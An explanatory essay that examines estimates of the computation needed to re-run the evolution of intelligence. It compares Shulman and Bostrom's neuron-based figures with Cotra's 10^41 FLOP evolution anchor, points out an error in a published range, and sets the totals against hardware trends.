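# How much computation would it take to re-run the evolution of intelligence?

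## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. According to the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence, human engineers, who have some foresight, can therefore produce it too. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The argument goes back at least to the 1970s, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still describes it as common.

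Computers can run a process of variation and selection, so someone with enough computing power could in principle evolve a mind instead of designing one. Some versions of the argument include an estimate of how much this would take. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimates that the requirement would still be out of reach after another century of hardware progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines includes an "evolution anchor" of about 10^41 arithmetic operations. Such estimates matter a great deal to one form of the argument and hardly at all to another.

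### Moravec's birds and Chalmers's two premises

Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford when he circulated an essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). His main complaint was that computers were about a million times too slow. He also compared AI research with aviation before the aeroplane, when "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". Intelligent animals similarly show that intelligence is possible. Moravec thought there were several independent examples to learn from, since octopuses and vertebrates evolved their large brains separately, from a common ancestor with little more than a primitive nerve net.

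In the second half of the analogy, engine power stands for processing power. Flight is very difficult with too little power for the weight, but with enough power, Moravec wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics later by experimenting on bad aeroplanes. The essay therefore makes two separate claims, that animals prove intelligence is possible and that engineers mainly lack processing speed.

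Moravec then reworked the material as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, drafted in July 1976 and revised in 1978. He added a general principle that we should not expect to find in nature any device too difficult for our technology to build, and conversely that designing the equal of something that evolved cannot be impossibly hard. This is too strong, because no laboratory in 1978 could build a living cell from scratch, yet cells are everywhere in nature. The principle is more plausible if "our technology" includes any technology we might eventually develop, but then it gives no reason to expect success soon.

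*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short file from the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, shares the essay's general optimism but doubts that faster computers would be enough. It argues that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful. It also objects to copying neural networks merely because animals have them, since there may be good designs that evolution could never reach. It adds that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels, perhaps on single cells that had not yet evolved sex. An engineer may not need to repeat those years, so an estimate of the computation required may not need to include them.

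The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most compact form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced it to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. By "before long", Chalmers meant within centuries. His support for the second premise is simply that evolution produced intelligence without using intelligence or forethought, so people using their intelligence should in principle be able to do it much faster.

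One can resist the argument by supposing that evolution had supernatural help, enormous luck, or a history too complicated for us ever to duplicate. Chalmers answered by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. This doesn't refute the objections, but someone who thinks that extraordinary luck was involved now has to reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept. The objection about a complicated history still applies. In a later reply to commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed out that engineers need not reproduce the whole history of life, only some process similar enough to yield an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route. He still thought the doubts about complexity and luck were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument that we could simulate a human brain directly.

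### Problem difficulty and evolutionary algorithms

Neither Moravec's analogy nor Chalmers's premises specify how the engineers will do it. They might run evolution on a computer, or they might only take heart from the fact that evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom separated these two thoughts. What they call the argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
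2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult.
4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably build it before too long.

"Non-hard" describes a world in which a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and in which most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, workable designs are so rare that perhaps one in 10^1000 planets with life evolves one. The inhabitants of that planet would also find that evolution had produced intelligence there, so premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone.

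Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks, because a problem that was manageable for evolution may not be manageable for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say that accepting the premise requires some optimism about researchers' ability to find clever solutions, and that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. But too much optimism makes the argument pointless. If researchers can solve problems that would defeat any blind search, it no longer matters whether a blind search once solved this one. The argument from problem difficulty is therefore most useful to people who are moderately optimistic about AI researchers' abilities.

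The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to apply, on a human timescale, as much cumulative selection as our ancestors underwent. Running evolution on those computers should then produce some systems with human-level intelligence.

Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms needs an estimate of computation. The argument from problem difficulty does assume that the finished mind will run on affordable hardware, but it doesn't depend on how much computing the evolutionary search took, because engineers may search in some other way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic who warns that engineers may have to evolve their flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers built aeroplanes without doing this. The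 flight analogy therefore gives decent support to the argument from problem difficulty but almost none to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, since the success of the aeroplane doesn't show how much work it would take to evolve one.

The hardware premise depends on how much computation is needed and how much will be available by some date, so the rapid improvement of computers is not enough to establish it. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a preview of a later book, Moravec estimated that computers' capacity was growing about ten million times as fast as nervous systems grew during our evolution. That ratio compares only rates of growth, and how soon computers reach the required capacity also depends on how far they still have to go. If the computation needed is absurdly large, the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails, but the argument from problem difficulty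 is unaffected. Shulman and Bostrom fall back on the argument from problem difficulty for this reason.

### Units, and a small case of artificial evolution

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^19 and 10^22 are three orders of magnitude apart.

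Cotra's 10^41 is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give the speed, in "FLOPS", that a computer would need to re-run evolution in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their figures have to be raised by about seven and a half orders of magnitude to compare them with hers.

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that varies candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists three main parts: an encoding for each candidate, as DNA encodes an organism; a fitness function, which scores the candidates to determine which survive; and a method of reproduction, typically random mutation combined with mixing two parents' codes. The 2012 paper uses the term "genetic algorithms", which are one of several families of evolutionary algorithm. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) also lists genetic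 programming, evolutionary strategies and artificial life.

In 1986 the biologist Richard Dawkins described a toy program that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, 28 characters long including spaces. It starts with 28 random characters, makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that matches the line in the most places, and repeats the process from that copy. In the run Dawkins printed, the program reached the line in 43 generations. With 27 possible characters in each of 28 places, there are about 10^40 possible strings, so pure guessing would be hopeless. If each generation has, say, 100 copies, selection finds the line after 4,300 candidates, about 36 orders of magnitude fewer than the number of possible strings.

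The example makes evolution look easier than it is, as Dawkins warned, because the program measures progress towards a distant goal and natural selection has no such goal. Its fitness function also takes unrealistically little computation. Scoring a candidate takes 28 comparisons, so the whole run takes about 120,000. Intelligence has no target line to compare candidates with, so testing a design for a brain means letting the brain develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom note that even in ordinary uses of these algorithms, the fitness function typically takes the most computation. Suppose that testing one brain takes a day on the machine described above. The same search through 4,300 candidates then takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude more than the line from *Hamlet*, and evolving intelligence would surely take more candidates than that.

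### Three quantities

People who talk about "the computation needed to evolve intelligence" may have any of three things in mind.

One quantity to estimate is the *neural computation* of the past, meaning all the work that animals' brains did from the first neurons to the first humans. To estimate it, one multiplies the number of neurons alive at a typical moment by the operations each performs per second, and then by the number of seconds. The operations per second are hard to estimate because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. One has to estimate how many FLOP a computer would need to imitate a neuron for a second, which depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour one thinks is worth imitating.

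Re-running evolution on a computer would also take computation to simulate the environment, including the animals' bodies, their food, their predators and the ground they walk on. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution already had a physical world, which a programmer would have to simulate. They doubt that this world would need to be realistic, and point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract surroundings, but they grant that a simulation accurate down to the microphysics would be completely infeasible. The total computation could therefore be anywhere from slightly more than the neural computation to vastly more.

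The *engineer's cost* is the amount of computation needed to produce intelligence without re-enacting evolutionary history. Much of natural selection went into problems an engineer can skip. Computers run on electricity, for instance, so the engineer doesn't need to evolve the molecules that supply a cell with energy. Evolution also kept producing mutations that were reliably lethal, and it selected for intelligence only where the benefits outweighed the need for extra food and the slower growth to maturity. An engineer can select for intelligence directly, with a graded series of tests. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be very large but see no good way to estimate them, since 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude would all be consistent with what they know.

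These savings are risky because, as Hannun describes, each assumption added to a simulation may be wrong and close off the path to intelligence. But he also says that a simulation with few built-in assumptions wastes most of its computation on uninteresting behaviour. He suggests starting from a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms, which would skip some three billion years of evolution. This is a reasonable bet, but it assumes that nothing essential to minds depends on simulating those years.

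Most of the published numbers serve as upper bounds, but what a bound implies depends on the quantity it applies to. If brains performed at most 10^41 operations over evolutionary history, that fact does not provide a method for producing intelligence. The figure excludes the computation needed to simulate the environment, so it does not limit the total needed to simulate evolution. It limits the computation an engineer would need only if an environment that takes little computation is enough, or if savings elsewhere offset the demands of a more complex one.

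An upper bound on the computation needed for the simulation would show that anyone with that much computing power could run the process once. Whether one run is enough depends on premise 2. Nobody knows the starting conditions of life on Earth well enough to replay its actual history, so a simulation would be a fresh attempt with different chance events. If intelligence is non-hard in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, a few attempts should succeed. If it took great luck, the bound has to be multiplied by the number of attempts needed, and with odds of one in 10^1000 per attempt, no conceivable reduction in computation would make the simulation feasible.

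Given premise 2, though, the computation needed for the simulation is also an upper bound on what the engineer needs, since an engineer can always run the full simulation instead of taking shortcuts. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is meant to establish this bound by identifying a method that would work and estimating the computation it requires. If that much computation is within reach, then so is AGI. If it is far out of reach, AGI may still be feasible, because an upper bound doesn't tell us the minimum computation required. Shulman and Bostrom state explicitly that running evolution is one way to produce intelligence and need not be the easiest, so a bound of 10^41 FLOP, or of 10^60, is compatible with someone building AGI by another method with a minute fraction of that computation.

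## Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

If we measure evolution's search by the number of organisms that took part in it, almost all of it happened among microbes. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people.

Shulman and Bostrom leave out microbes, arguing that the insights an AI researcher needs are plausibly in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. This excludes about three quarters of the history of life and reduces the number of organisms by about eleven orders of magnitude.

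The physicist Eric Baum would have been less willing to skip the earlier period. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), he argued that evolution improved its own method of searching. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the example of a gene called *ey*, which in effect codes for "build an eye here". Once genomes contained such units, evolution could try new arrangements of eyes, legs and shells, where earlier it could only make small chemical changes that mostly did nothing useful. Baum thought evolution had worked for billions of years before it found this organisation. An engineer can write a modular encoding by hand, so leaving out the earlier period may be harmless, but the engineer's ingenuity then replaces part of the search.

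### From insects to 10^25 neurons

The number of animals is a poor guide to how much computation is needed, because a honeybee's brain takes far more work to simulate than a gnat's. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. They start with insects because insects dominate animal life on land; ants alone make up about 15–20% of the mass of land animals.

A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000. Most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom assume that each of the 10^19 insects has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, for a total of 10^25. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 humans with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so our ancestors contributed less than one ten-millionth of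 the total.

Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overestimate the number of neurons. If the average insect has 3,000 neurons, their insect total is about thirty times too large. The factor of ten they add for other animals is a round number that they don't break down. Their calculation also runs all 10^25 neurons for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. Correcting all of this would probably lower the answer by only one or two orders of magnitude, while the choice of neuron model can change it by ten orders of magnitude.

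### The computation per neuron

A program simulates a neuron by storing a few numbers that describe the neuron's state and updating them many times per simulated second. The simplest models of a firing neuron add up the incoming signals and fire when the sum passes a threshold. Shulman and Bostrom put such models at about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or one operation per millisecond. This estimate is slightly low, since a standard version of the model takes about five operations per millisecond.

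The Hodgkin–Huxley model represents the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane by tracking the voltage across it and three quantities that describe how far the sodium and potassium channels are open. This takes 1,200,000 FLOP/s. A multicompartment model divides the neuron's branches into thousands of short segments, each with its own voltage. Each segment takes roughly as much computation as a whole Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, so the full model takes three to four orders of magnitude more. A program can also represent a group of neurons by a few numbers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this takes two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple models, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

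The low and middle figures leave out most of the computation at the synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists whole-brain estimates from the 2008 brain emulation study that Shulman and Bostrom used. By those estimates, running a human brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s as a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 with detailed electrophysiology and 10^25 with the cells' chemistry. For 10^11 neurons, the spiking network takes 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, ten thousand times the figure for a simple neuron. We would expect about that difference if a human neuron has thousands of synapses and each takes about as much computation as the simple cell body.

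Insect neurons have fewer synapses than human neurons, with a few hundred each in the fruit fly, so the correction for 10^25 mostly insect neurons should be closer to two or three orders of magnitude than four. AI Impacts also estimate the brain's capacity from how fast it passes messages between neurons, and get roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 10^5 to 3 × 10^6 FLOP/s per human neuron, which is around the Hodgkin–Huxley figure. The estimate relies on the untested assumption that brains and computers have a similar ratio of communication to arithmetic.

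Actual simulations have used more computation than the textbook figures imply. In 2006 researchers simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments and about 500 synapses each, on an IBM Blue Gene machine with a capacity of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Simulating one second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds. If the program used the machine's full capacity, which programs rarely do, it performed about 3 × 10^9 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. Six Hodgkin–Huxley compartments should take about 7 × 10^6 FLOP. Better software would reduce the difference, but the example suggests treating the textbook figures as minimums for their level of detail.

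None of this settles which level of detail is right, because nobody knows which features of neurons determined whether a brain worked.

### An error in the printed range

To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer has to simulate everything 10^9 times faster than it happened. The required speed is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP/s per neuron) = 10^34 × (FLOP/s per neuron).

The last column of the table gives the total for the whole run, which stays the same even if a slower machine takes longer than a year.

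| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range is consistent with their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low, because the most abstract models on their list give 10^34. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one arithmetic step about every seventeen minutes.

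The paper contains no explanation for the low figure, and the Oxford archive's publication record for Shulman and Bostrom's article lists no correction. A plausible guess is that someone subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice. Misreading the simple model's one operation per millisecond as one per second, and then subtracting three orders of magnitude, would give the same result. Bostrom repeated the calculation with the same range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), so the low figure reached many more readers than the original article did.

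The one-year run also has a problem that more hardware can't solve. Generations have to happen one after another, because parents must live before they can be selected. Extra processors let a programmer simulate more animals at once, but they don't shorten the sequence. To simulate a billion years in one year, a model that updates every millisecond of simulated time has to complete each update in a trillionth of a second. A single clock cycle of a 4-gigahertz processor takes 250 times as long. Even if such a machine updated every neuron on Earth once per cycle, it would need 250 years to simulate a billion years. The one-year run is best treated as a convention for comparing speeds. An actual project would have to use much shorter lives or far fewer generations.

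### A century of Moore's law

Shulman and Bostrom compared their range with the Japanese K computer, then the fastest in the world at about 10^16 FLOP/s. Commodity computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that another century of this growth would not close the gap, and that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could add only a few more orders of magnitude.

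A hundred years at that pace adds 14.9 orders of magnitude, taking a machine from 10^16 to about 8 × 10^30 FLOP/s. If the printed lower end of 10^31 were right, a machine would reach it only about six months after the century ended, and a few orders of magnitude from extra hardware would bring the date forward by decades. The pessimistic conclusion is much safer with the corrected lower end. From 10^16, it takes about 120 years to reach 10^34, 140 years to reach the 10^37 for simple neurons, and nearly 190 years to reach the top of the range.

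The fastest single computer may be the wrong comparison, because money can buy many machines at once. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014) invited readers to discuss the chapter of Bostrom's book that contains the estimate. In response, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed conservatively that a successful re-run of evolution would be worth about $500 billion, which would pay for something like 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or 10^20 FLOP/s in all. He gave Bostrom's range as 10^30 to 10^40, with a top end well below the printed 10^44, and so put the gap at 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, shrinking to between 5 and 15 after 35 years of hardware progress. He was more interested in the tail of the distribution, and wrote that even a 10% chance of such a project becoming affordable within 20 years might change his view of how soon AI could arrive.

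With the corrected figures, his computing budget fell short by 14 orders of magnitude for the most abstract neurons and 17 for simple ones. Hardware alone would supply about three orders of magnitude in 20 years, so a 10% chance of closing the gap in that time would have required a search that used far less computation.

Hardware has since kept roughly to the trend. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that led the TOP500 ranking at the end of 2025, runs at about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It is about 180 times as fast as the K computer was 14 years earlier, which works out to a tenfold increase roughly every six years. El Capitan is still about 16 orders of magnitude too slow for the abstract neurons and 19 for the simple ones.

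Chips designed for AI are faster, partly because they use less precise arithmetic, which is probably good enough for simple neuron models. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so a million of them would reach 10^21. At two dollars per chip per hour, Christiano's $500 billion would rent 28 million chips for a year, if that many were available. Their combined speed would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The remaining gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude for abstract neurons, 14.5 for simple ones and more than 21 at the top of the range.

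How long that gap takes to close depends on the price of computation. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, close to the recent trend for AI chips, a tenfold improvement takes almost nine years. The abstract version would then become affordable in about a hundred years and the simple version in about 130. At the faster rate that Shulman and Bostrom used, they would take roughly 77 and 97 years. A century of progress might now be just enough for the least detailed models, given half a trillion dollars and an exponential trend that doesn't slow. Transistors are already only tens of nanometres across, and it would be surprising if they allowed another eleven orders of magnitude of improvement.

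At two dollars an hour, the 3 × 10^44 FLOP for simple neurons would cost about 10^26 dollars in 2026. The world produces a little over 10^14 dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so the cost equals about a trillion years of world output.

These estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate brain development. Replying to Christiano in KatjaGrace's discussion, a commenter, leplen, pointed out that a neuron's own properties do not explain how the brain is organised, for example into two hemispheres, and asked how much computation that organisation would require. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome affects behaviour by directing how a brain grows. Shulman and Bostrom say that a fitness function would plausibly have to simulate this development, but the neuron models they use describe cells that have already grown and connected. A programmer could choose an encoding that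 turns into a finished network in very few steps. If the growth process itself matters, however, simulating it might take much more computation, and the 2012 paper gives no figure for this.

### Baum's creatures and Legg's shorter run

Baum had earlier measured the search by the number of creatures. Palermo quotes a very rough figure of 10^35 creatures for the search that led to humans, while a footnote by Shulman and Bostrom gives Baum's range as 10^30 to 10^40. The low end can't include microbes, because more than 10^30 of them are alive now. If about 5 × 10^30 cells were alive at any time and each lived for a year, four billion years would produce 2 × 10^40 cells, close to the high end.

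Baum used the number in an argument about how evolution searches. If evolution had tried every possible genome, treating each as a string of bits, 10^35 trials would have covered only the strings of about 116 bits, since 2^116 is about 10^35. Baum estimated that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long, so evolution must have built on partial successes, as Dawkins's program did. As an illustration, Baum imagined a search that finds the best n-bit program after only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 trials, which evolution may well have had. Nobody has such an algorithm, and Palermo doubts that fitting a fixed string of data is closely analogous to reproducing in a changing world. Still, the example shows that a plausible number of creatures is enough for a good search but far too few for a blind one.

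The neuron count can be used to convert a number of creatures into an amount of computation. If 10^19 insects are alive at any time and each lives for a year, 10^28 of them live over a billion years. Simulating 10^5 simple neurons for a year takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP, about three seconds on an H100. Each simulation is small, but all 10^28 together take 3 × 10^43 FLOP. This is a tenth of Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons, the share they assign to insects.

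Baum also argued that artificial evolution had achieved so little because it had fewer resources than natural evolution. Times Higher Education's *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*, a review of the book, describes evolving programs that learned to solve a block puzzle using a built-in function that counted the blocks already in place. Without such an evaluation function, the same method did poorly on Rubik's cube. "Evolution had vastly more computational resources than we do," Baum commented. The reviewer's account also suggests another explanation, since only the successful programs had a measure of progress.

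Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that an engineer could evolve intelligence in a much shorter run. He accepted that no computer in the foreseeable future could simulate evolution on the scale of a planet. Like Hannun, Legg would skip the three billion years before multicellular life. He would do this by giving the creatures a ready-made virtual body, and would then select directly for intelligence. He also suggested that the search could start from a model of the human neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning, and only adjust it.

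Shulman and Bostrom cite Legg's point that nervous systems evolved recently. Their estimate already includes the resulting reduction in computation, because their billion years begin after the three billion that Legg proposed to skip, so subtracting it from their range would count it twice. Better tests and a better starting point would reduce the computation further. Those reductions would have to be very large, since Shulman and Bostrom say that clever search might need to contribute as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

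Legg hoped each suggestion would gain several orders of magnitude, but still thought that computer power might be the biggest obstacle. He suggested that the closest anyone could come to nature's scale was a worldwide network of volunteers' machines, like the one that searches radio signals for extraterrestrial intelligence. That network had by then received more than two million years of donated computer time. At a generous 10^10 FLOP/s per machine, two million years comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons is nearly 21 orders of magnitude larger.

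## Cotra's evolution anchor

The other well-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated that animal brains performed about 10^41 FLOP over evolutionary history. This is about 3,000 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk, and she wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Evolution was one of six starting points for the forecast, and the one she had spent the least time on.

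Many people have relied on the result. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a survey about forecasts of transformative AI in which only people's own "inside view" ranked above Cotra's report as a source of their opinions.

### The six anchors

Cotra split the forecast into two questions: how much computation would it take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when will some project be able to afford that much? She used "transformative model" to mean a single trained system that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this as a proxy and said transformative AI might not take that form.

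Trends in prices and spending help with the second question. There was no similar trend to extend for the first, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into producing the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. The answer depends on what we count as producing a brain, and she made a different choice for each of her "anchors".

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation one brain does as it grows up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by roughly 1,000, partly because AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets, and partly because babies may be born with useful assumptions about the world that evolved. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since nobody had built transformative AI with them. This raised the median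 from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

Three more anchors start from the size of the brain. They assume a neural network that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed activity, ten times her figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A larger network needs more training data, and Cotra estimated how much more from existing models. What remains is the "effective horizon", which is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. For predicting the next word that may be a second, and for running a company it may be years. The short, medium and long versions have median horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. The long version works out at about one year-long episode of experience per parameter:

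10^16 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^7 seconds × 3 × 10^14 episodes ≈ 10^38 FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizons but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, only about 7.5 × 10^8. It is based on the idea that evolution searched through short genomes that build large brains, a much smaller space than that of all large brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

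| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The missing 10% is for the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors predicts.

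The evolution anchor is the most pessimistic of the six. It assumes that training starts from something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen neurons, and that human ingenuity improves very little on natural selection. Training a transformative model would then take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved.

### From 10^21 worms to 10^41 operations

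Cotra multiplied the time since neurons appeared by the number of animals alive at a typical moment and by the FLOP/s of a typical animal's nervous system.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. She rounded this to 10^16 seconds. For the population she used an online census of wild animals, which puts the number of nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, at between 10^20 and 10^22. She took 10^21. The nematode that biologists know best, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she gave each worm 10^4 FLOP/s, or a little over one operation per synapse per second. The total is

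10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Some animals have brains a hundred billion times as powerful as a nematode's, so Cotra used humans to check whether it was reasonable to treat every animal as a nematode. Today's 7 × 10^9 people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, contribute about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25. For almost all of the past there were no humans, and the fewer than 10^7 people alive before agriculture contributed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' contribution. Cotra concluded that the average animal in our evolutionary history was tiny and performed very few operations.

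Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, reaches the same total from different inputs, 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each. Its follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mistakenly gives the anchor as 10^45.

Cotra calls these animals our ancestors, but most of them were distant cousins. The count includes every worm on every branch of the animal family tree, whether or not that branch led towards humans. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the evolution of Australia's marsupials was necessary for human intelligence. It surely wasn't, but nobody could have known 500 million years ago which branches to drop. Such branches should be counted when measuring the whole search, but including them makes the count far too high as an estimate of the least computation that could have produced us.

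### Testing the inputs

The rounded figure of 10^16 seconds is too short by a factor of two or three. It equals about 320 million years, while 600 million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds. The billion years of evolution that Cotra mentions in the same passage would be 3 × 10^16 seconds.

Cotra's estimate of 10^21 nematodes holds up well. Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues published a global survey in 2019, using 6,759 soil samples, and estimated that 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes live in the top 15 centimetres of the world's soils. The seabed covers 3.6 × 10^14 square metres and, at typical densities of 10^5 to 10^6 nematodes per square metre, adds between 4 × 10^19 and 4 × 10^20. The total is 5 to 8 × 10^20, close to Cotra's figure. There were fewer nematodes before life colonised the land, because soils as we know them did not exist, but this probably changes the average population over time by less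 than a factor of two.

The estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode is much less certain. It follows the same reasoning as a 2020 report on the human brain by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's central estimate assumes about 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal about once a second, at about one FLOP per signal. But his range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. If the same uncertainty applies to worms, a nematode performs between 100 and 10^6 FLOP/s, and the evolution anchor could be between 10^39 and 10^43 FLOP.

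The upper half of that range may suit worms better, because most neurons in *C. elegans* don't fire in separate pulses as ours do. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and they pass signals on continuously, so counting one operation per pulse doesn't apply well to them. A program that updated each of the 7,500 synapses a hundred times a second would perform 7.5 × 10^5 FLOP/s, which raises the total to almost 10^43.

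Cotra's comparison with humans also leaves out the animals in between, and insects may well perform more computation than nematodes. The wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, completed in 2024, contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. If all of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 insects had brains like this, they would perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s at one FLOP per synapse per second, fifty times as much as the nematodes. Most insects are much smaller than fruit flies, though. If each insect had 3,000 neurons, with as many synapses per neuron as the fly, the total would be about 10^25 FLOP/s, the same as for the nematodes. So both Astral Codex Ten articles are wrong to treat all other animals as negligible. Insects have existed for over 400 million years, and adding them while correcting the length of time gives a total of roughly 4 × 10^41 to 10^43 FLOP, before any allowance for fish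 and other vertebrates.

### Why the 2012 figure is 3,000 times larger

Comparing the two estimates factor by factor shows why they differ. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 nematodes have 3 × 10^23 neurons. At 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode, that is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

| Quantity | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | about 30 |
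| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | 30 |
| Seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 | 3 |
| Total (FLOP) | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | about 3,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of three for time, partly because they disagree on the number of years (a billion against 600 million) and partly because Cotra rounded. They differ by a factor of 30 for the number of neurons because Shulman and Bostrom counted mainly insects, while Cotra counted only worms.

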